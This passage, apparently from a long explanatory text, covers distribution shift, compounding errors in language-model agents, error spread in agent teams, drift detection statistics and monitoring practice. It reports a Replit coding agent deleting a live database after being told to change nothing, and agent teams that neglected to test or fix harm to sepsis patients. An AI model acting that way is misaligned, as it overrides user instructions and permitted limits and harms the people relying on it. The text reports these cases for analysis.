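More accurate models can also make joint failures rarer even if their remaining mistakes overlap more. Suppose the five lenders cut their wrongful refusals from 10% to 4%, but the share of mistakes from a common source rises from half to three quarters. The number of creditworthy applicants whom all five refuse still falls, from about 5,000 to about 3,000 per 100,000.

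The gain may be smaller in practice. Toups and colleagues found that when one commercial system improved, most of its newly correct answers were in cases that another system already got right. On average, only 10% were in cases that both of the other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected.

Variety can help more directly in a market, because when programs have different aims, their trades can offset one another. Suppose that whenever a price falls by 1%, some programs sell enough to lower it by another 0.8%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to 5% in total. If other programs buy when prices fall, and their purchases reduce that 0.8% to 0.5%, the total fall is only 2%.

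This protection lasts only while the buyers keep buying. If their programs stop because prices look abnormal, as many did on 6 May 2010, the total returns to 5%. *The Flash Crash* found that bargain hunters bought the E-Mini at much lower prices, and longer-term investors then pushed its price back up. Those buyers had different reasons for trading than the firms that were selling. Programs from five different suppliers would offer little protection if all five stopped buying at the same point.

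## Language-model agents that act over many steps

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over several steps. It has a far wider choice of actions than the program that sold futures on 6 May 2010, which could only sell faster or slower. The agent can search records, send an email, change a setting or run a program it has just written, and nobody lists the possible actions in advance.

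Suppose the invented company uses an agent to resolve complaints about blocked payments. A customer, Ana Silva, writes that her order failed. The agent looks her up, reads her payment history, concludes that the block was a mistake, puts her card on the allow list, lowers her account's risk rating and sends an apology. Each action affects what it sees next. If the search returns two customers called Ana Silva and the agent opens the wrong record, the history it reads is genuine, and every later action makes sense for that customer. But the wrong card is now on the allow list, and the customer who complained still can't pay.

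When a language-model agent makes a mistake, it has to continue from the situation that mistake created. If its training and testing consisted mostly of successful runs, they contained few such situations, so an early error causes a distribution shift for the rest of the task. By contrast, when a fraud model misjudges one payment, the next payment usually comes from the same mix of customers as before.

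### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about four in ten 50-step tasks will contain at least one error. In practice, steps are not independent, so the true share can be much lower or higher.

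An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without one. If it notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate rises to about 90%. The agent can repair a mistyped search this way, but not an email it has already sent.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of complaints but gets one step in ten wrong on the other 10%, which involve a merchant with an unfamiliar refund system. Its average success per step is still 99%, and it again completes about 90% of tasks without an error. But the failures all fall on that merchant's customers, and running those tasks a second time won't help. If the refund system spreads to 20% of complaints, the agent's success rate drops to about 80%, even though it handles each kind of complaint as well as before.

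The formula also does not measure how much damage a failed task does. With independent errors at 1% per step, a 50-step task averages 0.5 wrong actions. If the agent instead gets half of the remaining steps wrong after its first mistake, because it is working on the wrong record, the share of error-free tasks is still 61%, but the average number of wrong actions rises to about 5.6.

### Right once and right every time

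Companies often choose a model by its accuracy on single attempts, which can hide how often it fails when it has to be right repeatedly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers had each of 18 models answer every question six times.

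The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter test counts a family of four questions as solved only if the model answers each one correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on that test, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small gaps between models also became much wider. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

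The results also show that the independence assumption fails for repeated tries at the same question. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If all 16 tries were independent, it would solve 49% of families, but it solved 80.5% because it tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Across the four variants in a family, however, errors were almost independent. Treating the variants as unrelated questions predicts 77.4%, close to the actual figure. So a model that passes a test on one wording of a task may still fail on a slightly different wording, and a company can't rule this out by repeating the original test.

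Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models rarely failed the other three. A company that uses a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer errors than if the two models failed independently.

Many of the mistakes would be hard to spot in a business record. When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, which matters for an agent that works from scanned invoices or screenshots. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

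These figures are not error rates for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail and had the models answer in a single turn without tools. People who tried the original questions without tools were right 91% of the time, but the researchers did not test whether people could be right 16 times in a row.

### Foreseeing what one change sets off

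An agent also has to anticipate what its actions will do. This can be difficult in business software, because changing one field in a record may trigger rules that change others. Setting a support ticket to top priority might assign it to a team, start a deadline timer, notify a manager and create a second record to track the escalation. Each company writes its own rules and edits them over time.

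Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, describe this as

s(t+1) ~ P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t), c),

where s(t) is the state of the records, a(t) is the agent's action and c is the set of rules on that company's system. When an administrator edits a rule, the same action on the same records has a different result. For an agent that learned from past changes, this is concept shift, and nothing in the records themselves gives it away. Unlike the motives of fraudsters, however, the rules are written down, and an agent with the right access can read them.

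The researchers, most of whom work at the business-software company ServiceNow, built a test called CascadeBench. They created artificial sets of tables and rules on a working ServiceNow system, took one action and used the system's log to record every field that changed. Each action set off three to seven rules. A model then had to predict the changes. Its score is the number of changes that appear in both the prediction and the log, divided by the number that appear in either.

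When given every relevant rule, four leading models of the time scored 38% to 42%. A smaller model with extra training on such changes scored highest, at 51%. Without the rules, all the models scored between 7% and 12%. When the models had the rules and only had to name the right table and field, not the new value, scores rose to between 53% and 62%.

In one example, marking a supplier's invoice as fully matched set off six rules and 44 changes. The model predicted 22 changes, of which 15 were right, for an overlap of 29%. It predicted the effects of the first two rules well, but missed that the last ones would update the invoice's line items and create a record for paying out money. An agent that relied only on this forecast could start a payment while appearing to edit a status field.

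Nair and colleagues analysed this case and one other by hand. In both, the model found 75% to 85% of the changes made by the first two rules but only 4% to 11% of those made by later ones. It often left out most of the fields in newly created records, and it assumed that a rule would change one record when the rule went through a whole list. Two cases are too few to establish how quickly accuracy usually falls along a chain of rules, but they show that the model failed at reasoning, since it had all the rules.

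Extra training helped little when the rules were new. Two of the specially trained models scored 82% and 92% on systems like those in their training data, but both scored about 40% on CascadeBench, where the tables and rules were unfamiliar. That was only slightly better than the same models without the training. Letting a model look up the rules worked better. The four leading models scored about 10% with no rules, 30% to 32% when they could search the live system, and around 40% when the researchers supplied the right rules. Searching therefore produced roughly 70% of the improvement that came from supplying the rules.

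In a related test on ordinary ServiceNow systems, Claude Opus 4.6 became less accurate the further ahead it predicted, because each prediction built on the previous ones. When it could search for rules, its score fell from 45% on the first action to 20% by the fifth. Without searching, it fell from 40% to 11%. A real agent can reread the records after each action instead of relying on its forecast, but this helps only if it looks in the right tables, and only after the change has happened. The models in these tests are several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

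### When one agent's answer becomes another's input

Many companies divide a task among several agents, so that one gathers information, another drafts an answer and a third revises it. Whether an error persists to the end of the chain depends on how often the later agents correct it.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested how often this happens. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent in a chain received the original question and all the previous answers, then wrote its own version. They split each answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that reference facts and a language-model judge supported less. Their design also included chains of five and seven agents, but they report results only for chains of two and three.

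Unsupported content shrank along the chain. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Made less wrong | 19.4% |
| Error kept | 21.3% |
| Error made worse | 7.3% |
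| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in another way | 1.6% |

Errors grew in about one in fourteen cases, and less often at the second handover (5.6%) than at the first (8.9%). Answers that had drifted further from the original question tended to contain more unsupported claims.

Despite this improvement, factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in chains of three agents, partly because agents deleted or distorted true statements along with false ones. A single agent with access to reference documents was more accurate (0.815), although it left more unsupported claims. If the invented company's agents summarise a disputed payment, the third agent might remove a false claim about the delivery address but also drop the important fact that the customer was abroad.

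Some of the measured improvement may come from the choice of models. In the main runs, LLaMA-3-70B's average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places, which implies that LLaMA always went last. GPT-5.3's figures likewise imply that it always went first. A later agent could therefore score better just because it was a more cautious model. In a separate experiment that varied the order, GPT-5.3's answers scored 0.326 to 0.338 when it went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first (lower is better). Reading the other models' answers therefore does seem to have helped, though by less than the headline result suggests. Jamshidi and colleagues also report that when LLaMA wrote the first draft, rewriting by the other models added unsupported claims.

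All these agents wrote text, and a later version could replace an earlier one. An agent that has issued a refund or deleted a file leaves the next agent with a changed system as well as a message, which can't be undone by rewriting the message.

### Predicting how far an error will spread

A company with a team of agents would like to know in advance which errors will reach the final answer. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method called REPA, which measures each agent separately and then combines the measurements. The researchers run the same question twice, once as normal and once with an inserted error, and score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. For each agent they then fit two sets of numbers:

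difference in input = A × differences arriving from the source and other agents

difference in output = M × difference in input

A describes how incoming messages combine, and M describes how much of an error the agent passes on. Both are matrices because REPA tracks four kinds of error at once, including false facts and irrelevant content. To predict an error's effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies these matrices along every route through the team and adds up the products.

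Suppose a research agent passes on 60% of an error to two analysts, each analyst passes on half of what it receives, and a final agent gives the two analysts equal weight. Each analyst then contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of the original error to the final answer, for a total of 30%.

Yu and colleagues tested this on six ways of organising agents, using three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen. They compared the predicted and measured effects of errors under different conditions using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression, which relates the inserted error to the final answer and ignores the agents in between.

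REPA was much better at ranking the effects of errors than at predicting their size. Its average prediction error was 0.22 to 0.24 on differences that range from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Its rank correlation varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. REPA can therefore help in choosing which agent to repair first, but it predicts poorly how much harm an error will do. In one test, the researchers disabled one agent's function and allowed a single repair. Using REPA to choose which agent to repair raised the team's accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to its normal 32%.

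In the same experiments, a false fact inserted into one agent's input lowered the teams' accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same false fact, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The agents could often outvote or correct another agent's mistake, but they had little defence against correlated errors, which they all shared. In one arrangement where the agents exchanged messages freely, accuracy dropped from 38% to 8%.

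A distribution shift is more like the shared error. If the company changes what a code in its customer records means, every agent that reads the records will misread the code in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were inserted, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the same false fact.

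### Why a team may check less than one agent

Errors can also persist because no agent looks for them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could do both on the test data, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, and the budget for all 100 patients was $100,000.

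The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 points with two less capable models.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed the harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Each programmer worked on one part and handed it over, and agents that saw a problem often treated it as someone else's responsibility.

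Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This may be an overestimate, because the model that labelled the runs could see each run's outcome. It was instructed to ignore the outcomes, but it may still have looked harder for neglect in the runs that went badly. On another task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points), and the same behaviour clearly explained the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, so a company can't infer how a team will behave from one successful test.

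Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their two goals conflicted, so a single agent that caught more patients also spent more money. When a business faces such a conflict, the safer choice may not always be as clear as it is with sepsis.

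### When agents damaged live systems

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an American software platform, when the agent deleted the application's live database, even though Lemkin had told it to stop making changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted live data, and called this unacceptable. He said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation and that customers could restore a project from backups. He added that Replit had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

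The deletion was clearly a mistake, since the agent had been told to change nothing. The mistake was damaging because the agent's permissions let it reach live data from a development session. Only a written instruction protected the database from a wrong command. The missing documentation may have contributed, but the first remedy Masad listed was to separate the databases.

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Press reports blamed the agent. In February 2026, Amazon publicly attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have led to the same problem. It has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

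Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the failure does seem to have required excessive permissions. They don't explain why the agent took the harmful action, however. An engineer with the same access might have made the same change or stopped to ask a colleague.

Neither company blamed a shift in its data. Unfamiliar conditions may still have contributed, because an agent's earlier actions partly create the situation it faces, and a short public statement rarely describes that situation in detail. But in both cases, tighter permissions would have prevented the damage regardless of why the agent acted as it did.

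Companies may soon give agents broad permissions so that they can repair faults. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane that agents should respond first when a system fails and call a person only when they encounter something new. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. But an agent can repair a system only if it has permission to change it, and Hochstein predicts that agents will one day face a fault they don't understand, try to fix it and make it worse. The people who step in will have to work out the original fault and the effects of everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

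This is a forecast, and Hochstein describes no case in which it has happened. People make the same kind of mistake more slowly, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they first tried to repair the wrong service. Much depends on whether an agent can recognize a problem it can't solve. The results from Kelly and colleagues are not encouraging, since the models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases where they were wrong. But those models were answering simple questions and could not ask a person for help, so an agent with clear instructions on when to ask might do so more often.

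## Detecting a harmful shift before wrong actions accumulate

The damage from a faulty model or agent depends partly on how long it keeps acting. A simple estimate is

total extra wrong actions = extra wrong actions per day × days until someone detects and stops them.

In the invented company, a rise of half a standard deviation in every score causes about 14,000 extra wrongful blocks a day. The total is about 580 if the company stops them within an hour, but 420,000 if it waits 30 days for the first confirmed outcomes. At £5 each, the cost rises from about £2,900 to £2.1 million.

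A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation would cause about 48,000 extra wrongful blocks over the same 30 days, more than the larger shift causes in three days.

### What each signal can reveal

The company can watch several signals, which arrive at different times and reveal different problems.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Within minutes | Covariate shift, broken data | Concept shift |
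| Scores | Within minutes | Input changes that affect the model, large label shifts | Concept shift |
| Number of blocks | Within minutes | Score changes near the threshold, a wrongly set threshold | Concept shift, errors that cancel out |
| Reviews and complaints | Hours to days | Wrongful blocks | Missed fraud, customers who leave without complaining |
| Confirmed outcomes | 30 to 180 days | All three kinds of shift among allowed payments | Errors among blocked payments |

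A jump in blocked payments is easy to see. The company normally blocks about 229 payments an hour, and chance typically moves that figure by about 15 either way. After a rise of half a standard deviation, it blocks more than 800 an hour. Payment volumes vary with the time of day, so the fairest comparison is with the same hour a week earlier.

A concept shift, such as thieves switching to small supermarket purchases, is much harder to see. If thieves replace 200 of the 500 daily purchases that the model would have blocked with ones that it allows, daily blocks fall from 5,495 to 5,295, a drop that a quiet Sunday could easily cause. After 30 days the model has let through 6,000 extra frauds, and the only early sign was a slight fall in blocks, which staff might welcome.

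### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test compares old data with new data and measures whether they differ by more than chance would explain. One of the most common is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(x) be the share of payments that score x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares,

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

and at the 5% level it raises an alarm when

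D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m),

where n and m are the numbers of old and new payments.

If every score rises by half a standard deviation, D is about 0.20. With a very large old sample and 100 new payments, the alarm level is 0.136, so the test will usually detect the change. The company receives 100 payments in under ten seconds.

With a lot of data, the test also detects changes too small to matter. If both samples contain a million payments, the alarm level falls to about 0.002. A rise in scores of only 0.005 standard deviations, which causes about 70 extra wrongful blocks a day, is then enough to trigger the alarm.

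The same test can be slow to detect a serious change among the highest scores. Suppose the share of payments above the blocking threshold doubles from 0.5% to 1%, while lower scores stay almost the same. D may be only 0.005, and the test then needs about 74,000 new payments to detect the change. Counting blocked payments would reveal the change after a few thousand new payments. A company should therefore monitor the number of actions as well as the distribution of scores.

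Many companies use another measure, the population stability index (PSI). It divides the data into ranges and compares the old share q with the new share p in each:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this rule and four other detectors on census records over 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, with 100 on 29, with 150 on about 12, and with 250 or more on almost none. With ten ranges and only 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the alarm level. Even a company with a million payments a day would have this problem if it monitored each small merchant separately.

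A low false-alarm rate is not enough to recommend a detector. The KS test gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average and detected the strongest shifts on up to 90% of days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, also gave few false alarms, but with its standard settings it missed nearly every real shift.

The KS result is better than a company should expect. At the 5% level, one test a day should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Singh's data had 14 inputs, and independent daily tests of each would give at least one false alarm on about 15 of those days. The experiment may have counted an alarm only when several inputs changed together.

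### How false alarms multiply

Suppose the company tests 1,000 inputs for a shift every day at the 1% significance level. Even if nothing changes, it will get about ten false alarms a day. If a harmful shift occurs once a month, engineers will have to check about 300 false alarms for each real one, and they may stop checking.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable false-alarm rate among the tests. If the company tests each of the 1,000 inputs daily at the 0.001% level, it can expect one false alarm every 100 days. To trigger an alarm, the KS test then needs either a gap between old and new data that is about 50% larger or samples about 2.3 times as large. Larger samples are easy to collect for a company with a million payments a day, but hard for a business with 50. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in the experiment, but the paper's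 detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it.

Teams can also combine signals to reduce false alarms. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that acts only when several signals change together, such as an increase in missing values and a change in the model's predictions. If two signals each give a false alarm 1% of the time and are independent, both will give one at the same time only 0.01% of the time. In practice, the gain is smaller because one harmless event, such as a sale, can affect both. The team could also miss a harmful shift that affects only one signal.

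### Testing for harm instead of change

Even a perfect drift test would only show that the data had changed. When more customers pay at foreign hotels in July, the inputs change, but the model's decisions may be as good as before. Leest and colleagues note in their work on counterfactual testing that drift measures correlate only weakly with performance losses.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead tests whether the model's errors have increased. The method is sequential, so a company can check the result after every new outcome without increasing the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary test repeated every day at the 1% level would give three or four false alarms a year.

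The sequential test raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε.

U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate on the old data, and ε is the increase that the company will tolerate. L_t is a cautious lower estimate of the average error rate since monitoring began. Its margin is wide enough that, with probability 1 − α₁, it never exceeds the true average. With probability 1 − α₂, U is at least as high as the true error rate on the old data. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most α₁ + α₂. If each is 2.5%, that chance is at most 5%, however many times the company checks.

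Suppose U is 10% and ε is 2 percentage points, so the test raises an alarm when L_t is above 12%. Suppose also that the model is now wrong 15% of the time. After 1,000 outcomes the margin might be 6 points, which makes L_t 9%, so there is no alarm. After 10,000 outcomes the margin might be 2 points, which makes L_t 13%, so the test raises an alarm.

This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but the test can be slow because it averages over the whole period. If the model has been wrong 10% of the time for 300 days and its error rate then rises to 15%, the average takes another 200 days to reach 12%. The company could restart the test every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm. The test also requires outcomes, which for card fraud arrive months late.

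Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the method for cases where outcomes are not yet available. The researchers, all at J.P. Morgan, train a second model to predict how wrong the first will be in each case. The second model's predictions can be quite inaccurate, as long as it usually gives higher values to the cases with larger errors. They use old labelled data to choose a cutoff above which it flags a case as a likely large error. In use, the method tracks the share of flagged cases:

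L_t = share of new cases flagged − share of old cases flagged wrongly − margins for uncertainty

Suppose the second model flagged 10% of the old cases, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly, and flags 14% after a shift. If the margins total 1 point, L_t is 14 − 2 − 1 = 11%. The more sensitive of the two tests raises an alarm when L_t exceeds the 8% that the model correctly flagged before, plus a margin. With a margin of half a point, the limit is 8.5%, so an L_t of 11% triggers the alarm.

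The limit on false alarms now depends on the assumption that the share of wrongly flagged cases does not rise after the shift. Amoukou and colleagues found only slight violations of this assumption in real data. In experiments on four datasets with artificial shifts, their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

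They also trained models on 2014 census data from individual American states and tested them on other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, its alarms came about 430 cases after the shift began. The simpler method detected 1% of harmful shifts. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, since the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful.

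These results suggest that an alarm from this method deserves attention, but that the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred. The second model uses only the inputs, so it can't detect when thieves move to supermarket purchases. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can measure accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift.

### Tracing a shift to its source

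An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which may be in a system that another team runs. In Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, the proposed solution is a map of causes and effects that covers both the company's software and the outside world. It has three kinds of view, which engineers use in order:

1. A view of the whole system identifies which part, and therefore which team, the shift came from.
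2. A view of that part identifies the component that changed, such as a failed job or an out-of-date table.
3. If no internal fault explains the shift, a view of the environment helps to check for outside causes, such as a holiday.

For each quantity X on the map, engineers estimate P(X | direct causes of X), the probability of its values given whatever directly affects it. If a fraud score has changed but its relationship to its inputs has not, the change started further upstream. If the score has changed while its inputs are stable, the source is probably the fraud model or its software.

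When several things change at once, engineers can divide the effect among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose holiday shopping begins on the day of an update to the merchant model, and wrongful blocks rise from 5,000 to 19,000 a day. By recombining old and new data, engineers estimate that holiday shopping alone would have raised blocks to 8,000 and the update alone to 9,000. Holiday shopping therefore adds 3,000 blocks if it comes first and 10,000 if it comes second, for an average of 6,500. The update adds 4,000 if it comes first and 11,000 if it comes second, for an average of 7,500, and the two averages add up to the 14,000 extra blocks.

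The proposal contains no experiments. It would also require engineers to trace data from its source to each decision, and the researchers acknowledge that tracing individual records this way is still an open problem. If one team uses another's scores without telling anyone, the map will lack that connection.

The same four researchers tried part of the idea in their 2026 counterfactual tests, which separated changes in customers from faults in the data pipeline. But they treated customers' behaviour as a single unit instead of mapping its causes, and they have not yet tried the method in a working business.

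### What engineers do in practice

Most companies appear to use simpler methods. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations, mainly banks, financial technology firms and online retailers. Teams in six of the groups tracked their models' predictions, but only four groups tracked the resulting actions and four tracked business outcomes. Two had diagrams of how data moved through their systems, and none used causal graphs in production.

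Teams often relied on people to notice problems. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". That participant's team took a few months to notice that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data. Another team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in a data source. In two sessions, teams withheld the model's action from a small share of cases to learn what would have happened, much like a randomised holdout. Teams in two other sessions could not do this because of regulations or the risk to the business.

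In earlier interviews for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers similarly described releasing and maintaining models as manual work that took repeated attempts and the cooperation of several people. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, had expected that companies could largely automate this work.

For Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, 91 practitioners in 11 countries answered a survey. Of these, 77% monitored their live systems and 23% did not. The survey also measured how long it took to find and fix a problem:

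| Time to find and fix a problem | Share of practitioners | Extra wrongful blocks in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% | Under 14,000 |
| 1 to 2 days | 44% | 14,000 to 28,000 |
| 3 to 5 days | 23% | 42,000 to 70,000 |
| A week | 4% | 98,000 |
| More than a week | 12% | Over 98,000 |

These times probably understate the delay for hidden shifts. They cover all kinds of problems, including slow responses and crashes, which are easier to notice than wrong decisions. Practitioners also can't report how long it takes to find problems they never found. The sample may not be typical, as more than a third of the respondents lived in Pakistan and about half had three years' experience or less.

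More monitoring tools are now available, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use. No source covered the whole system, from incoming data to business results. Only two sources covered monitoring for concept drift, the fewest for any property, probably because it is hard to measure without outcomes. This leaves companies with the least help for the kind of shift that other signals are most likely to miss.

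### A bot-detection fault that lasted more than a month

Wrong decisions can continue for a long time even at a company with extensive monitoring. On 5 May 2026, Cloudflare began investigating two rules in its bot-detection service that were flagging traffic unexpectedly. The updates in Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) show how its estimate of the starting date changed:

| Date | Update |
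|---|---|
| 5 May | Cloudflare identifies the problem and disables the affected feature |
| 6 May | It dates the start of the problem to 1 April |
| 11 May | After a further review, it finds that the problem began before 1 April |
| 18 May | It gradually turns the rules back on and closes the incident |

About eight hours after its first notice, Cloudflare announced that it had disabled the feature, but by then the fault had existed for at least 34 days. The faulty rules flagged extra requests, as they would if more bots had arrived, and produced none of the kind of errors that customers saw in the outage of November 2025. In that outage, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers first saw errors.

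Cloudflare did not give a cause in the notice, so this may have been a software fault instead of a distribution shift. It said the problem affected some of the customers who used the service, but did not say how many requests the rules flagged or how many visitors were blocked as a result.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) studied 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that in 53% of them, people discovered the failure late, and only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and mostly involves language-model systems. The study also counts every incident in one of its six categories as silent by definition, which raises the figure.

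To correct past decisions, a company needs to know when the errors actually began. A Cloudflare customer who relied on the 6 May update and checked records only from 1 April onwards could have missed legitimate visitors whom the rules had flagged in March.

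## Human review, fallbacks and hard limits on automatic action

If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the invented company wrongly blocks a payment about every five seconds. Staff then have no time to design a response, so engineers have to decide in advance which cases people will review and what the software will do without the model (its fallback). They can also set hard limits, which are fixed rules outside the model that cap or stop its actions.

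### Passing uncertain cases to people

A model abstains when it leaves a case undecided and the software passes it to a person. Abstaining is worthwhile when a review costs less than the average cost of deciding automatically. In the invented company, a wrongful block costs £5 and a missed fraud costs £95. Suppose a review costs £2 and always gives the right answer. If the probability of fraud is p, allowing the payment costs £95 × p on average and blocking it costs £5 × (1 − p). Both figures are above £2 when p is between about 2% and 60%, so the software should hold those payments for staff to review. It should allow payments below that range and block payments above it.

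Abstention has two weaknesses after a shift. First, the range depends on the model's own scores, which may be wrong. If thieves move to £30 grocery payments, the model may give such a payment a 1% chance of fraud when the true figure is 6%. The software then allows the payment without human review.

The other weakness is that uncertain cases tend to arrive together, because one event can create thousands of them. When the company blocks about 19,000 payments a day and its staff can review 6,000, the backlog grows by 13,000 a day. After ten days it contains 130,000 payments, and a newly blocked customer waits about three weeks for a review.

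The backlog also lasts much longer than the shift. On a normal day the company blocks 5,495 payments, so staff have time to review only 505 cases from the backlog. They would need almost four weeks to clear the backlog from one bad day, and more than eight months for ten bad days. To clear one bad day's backlog within three days, the company would need enough staff for about 9,800 reviews a day, and on normal days those staff would be idle for more than two fifths of their time.

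Staff can use their time better by checking the threshold than by reviewing every case. Suppose they review a few hundred blocked payments at random and find that only 3% are fraudulent, compared with the usual 9%. At that rate, releasing a blocked payment costs £2.85 on average, and keeping it blocked costs £4.85. The company should therefore raise the threshold and release the backlog, except for any group of payments that is clearly riskier.

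### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. So many of these requests came at once that employees fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion.

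Waymo (2026) later gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. A car that asks for confirmation waits for an answer, which usually comes soon. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. It did not explain why the surge came so late.

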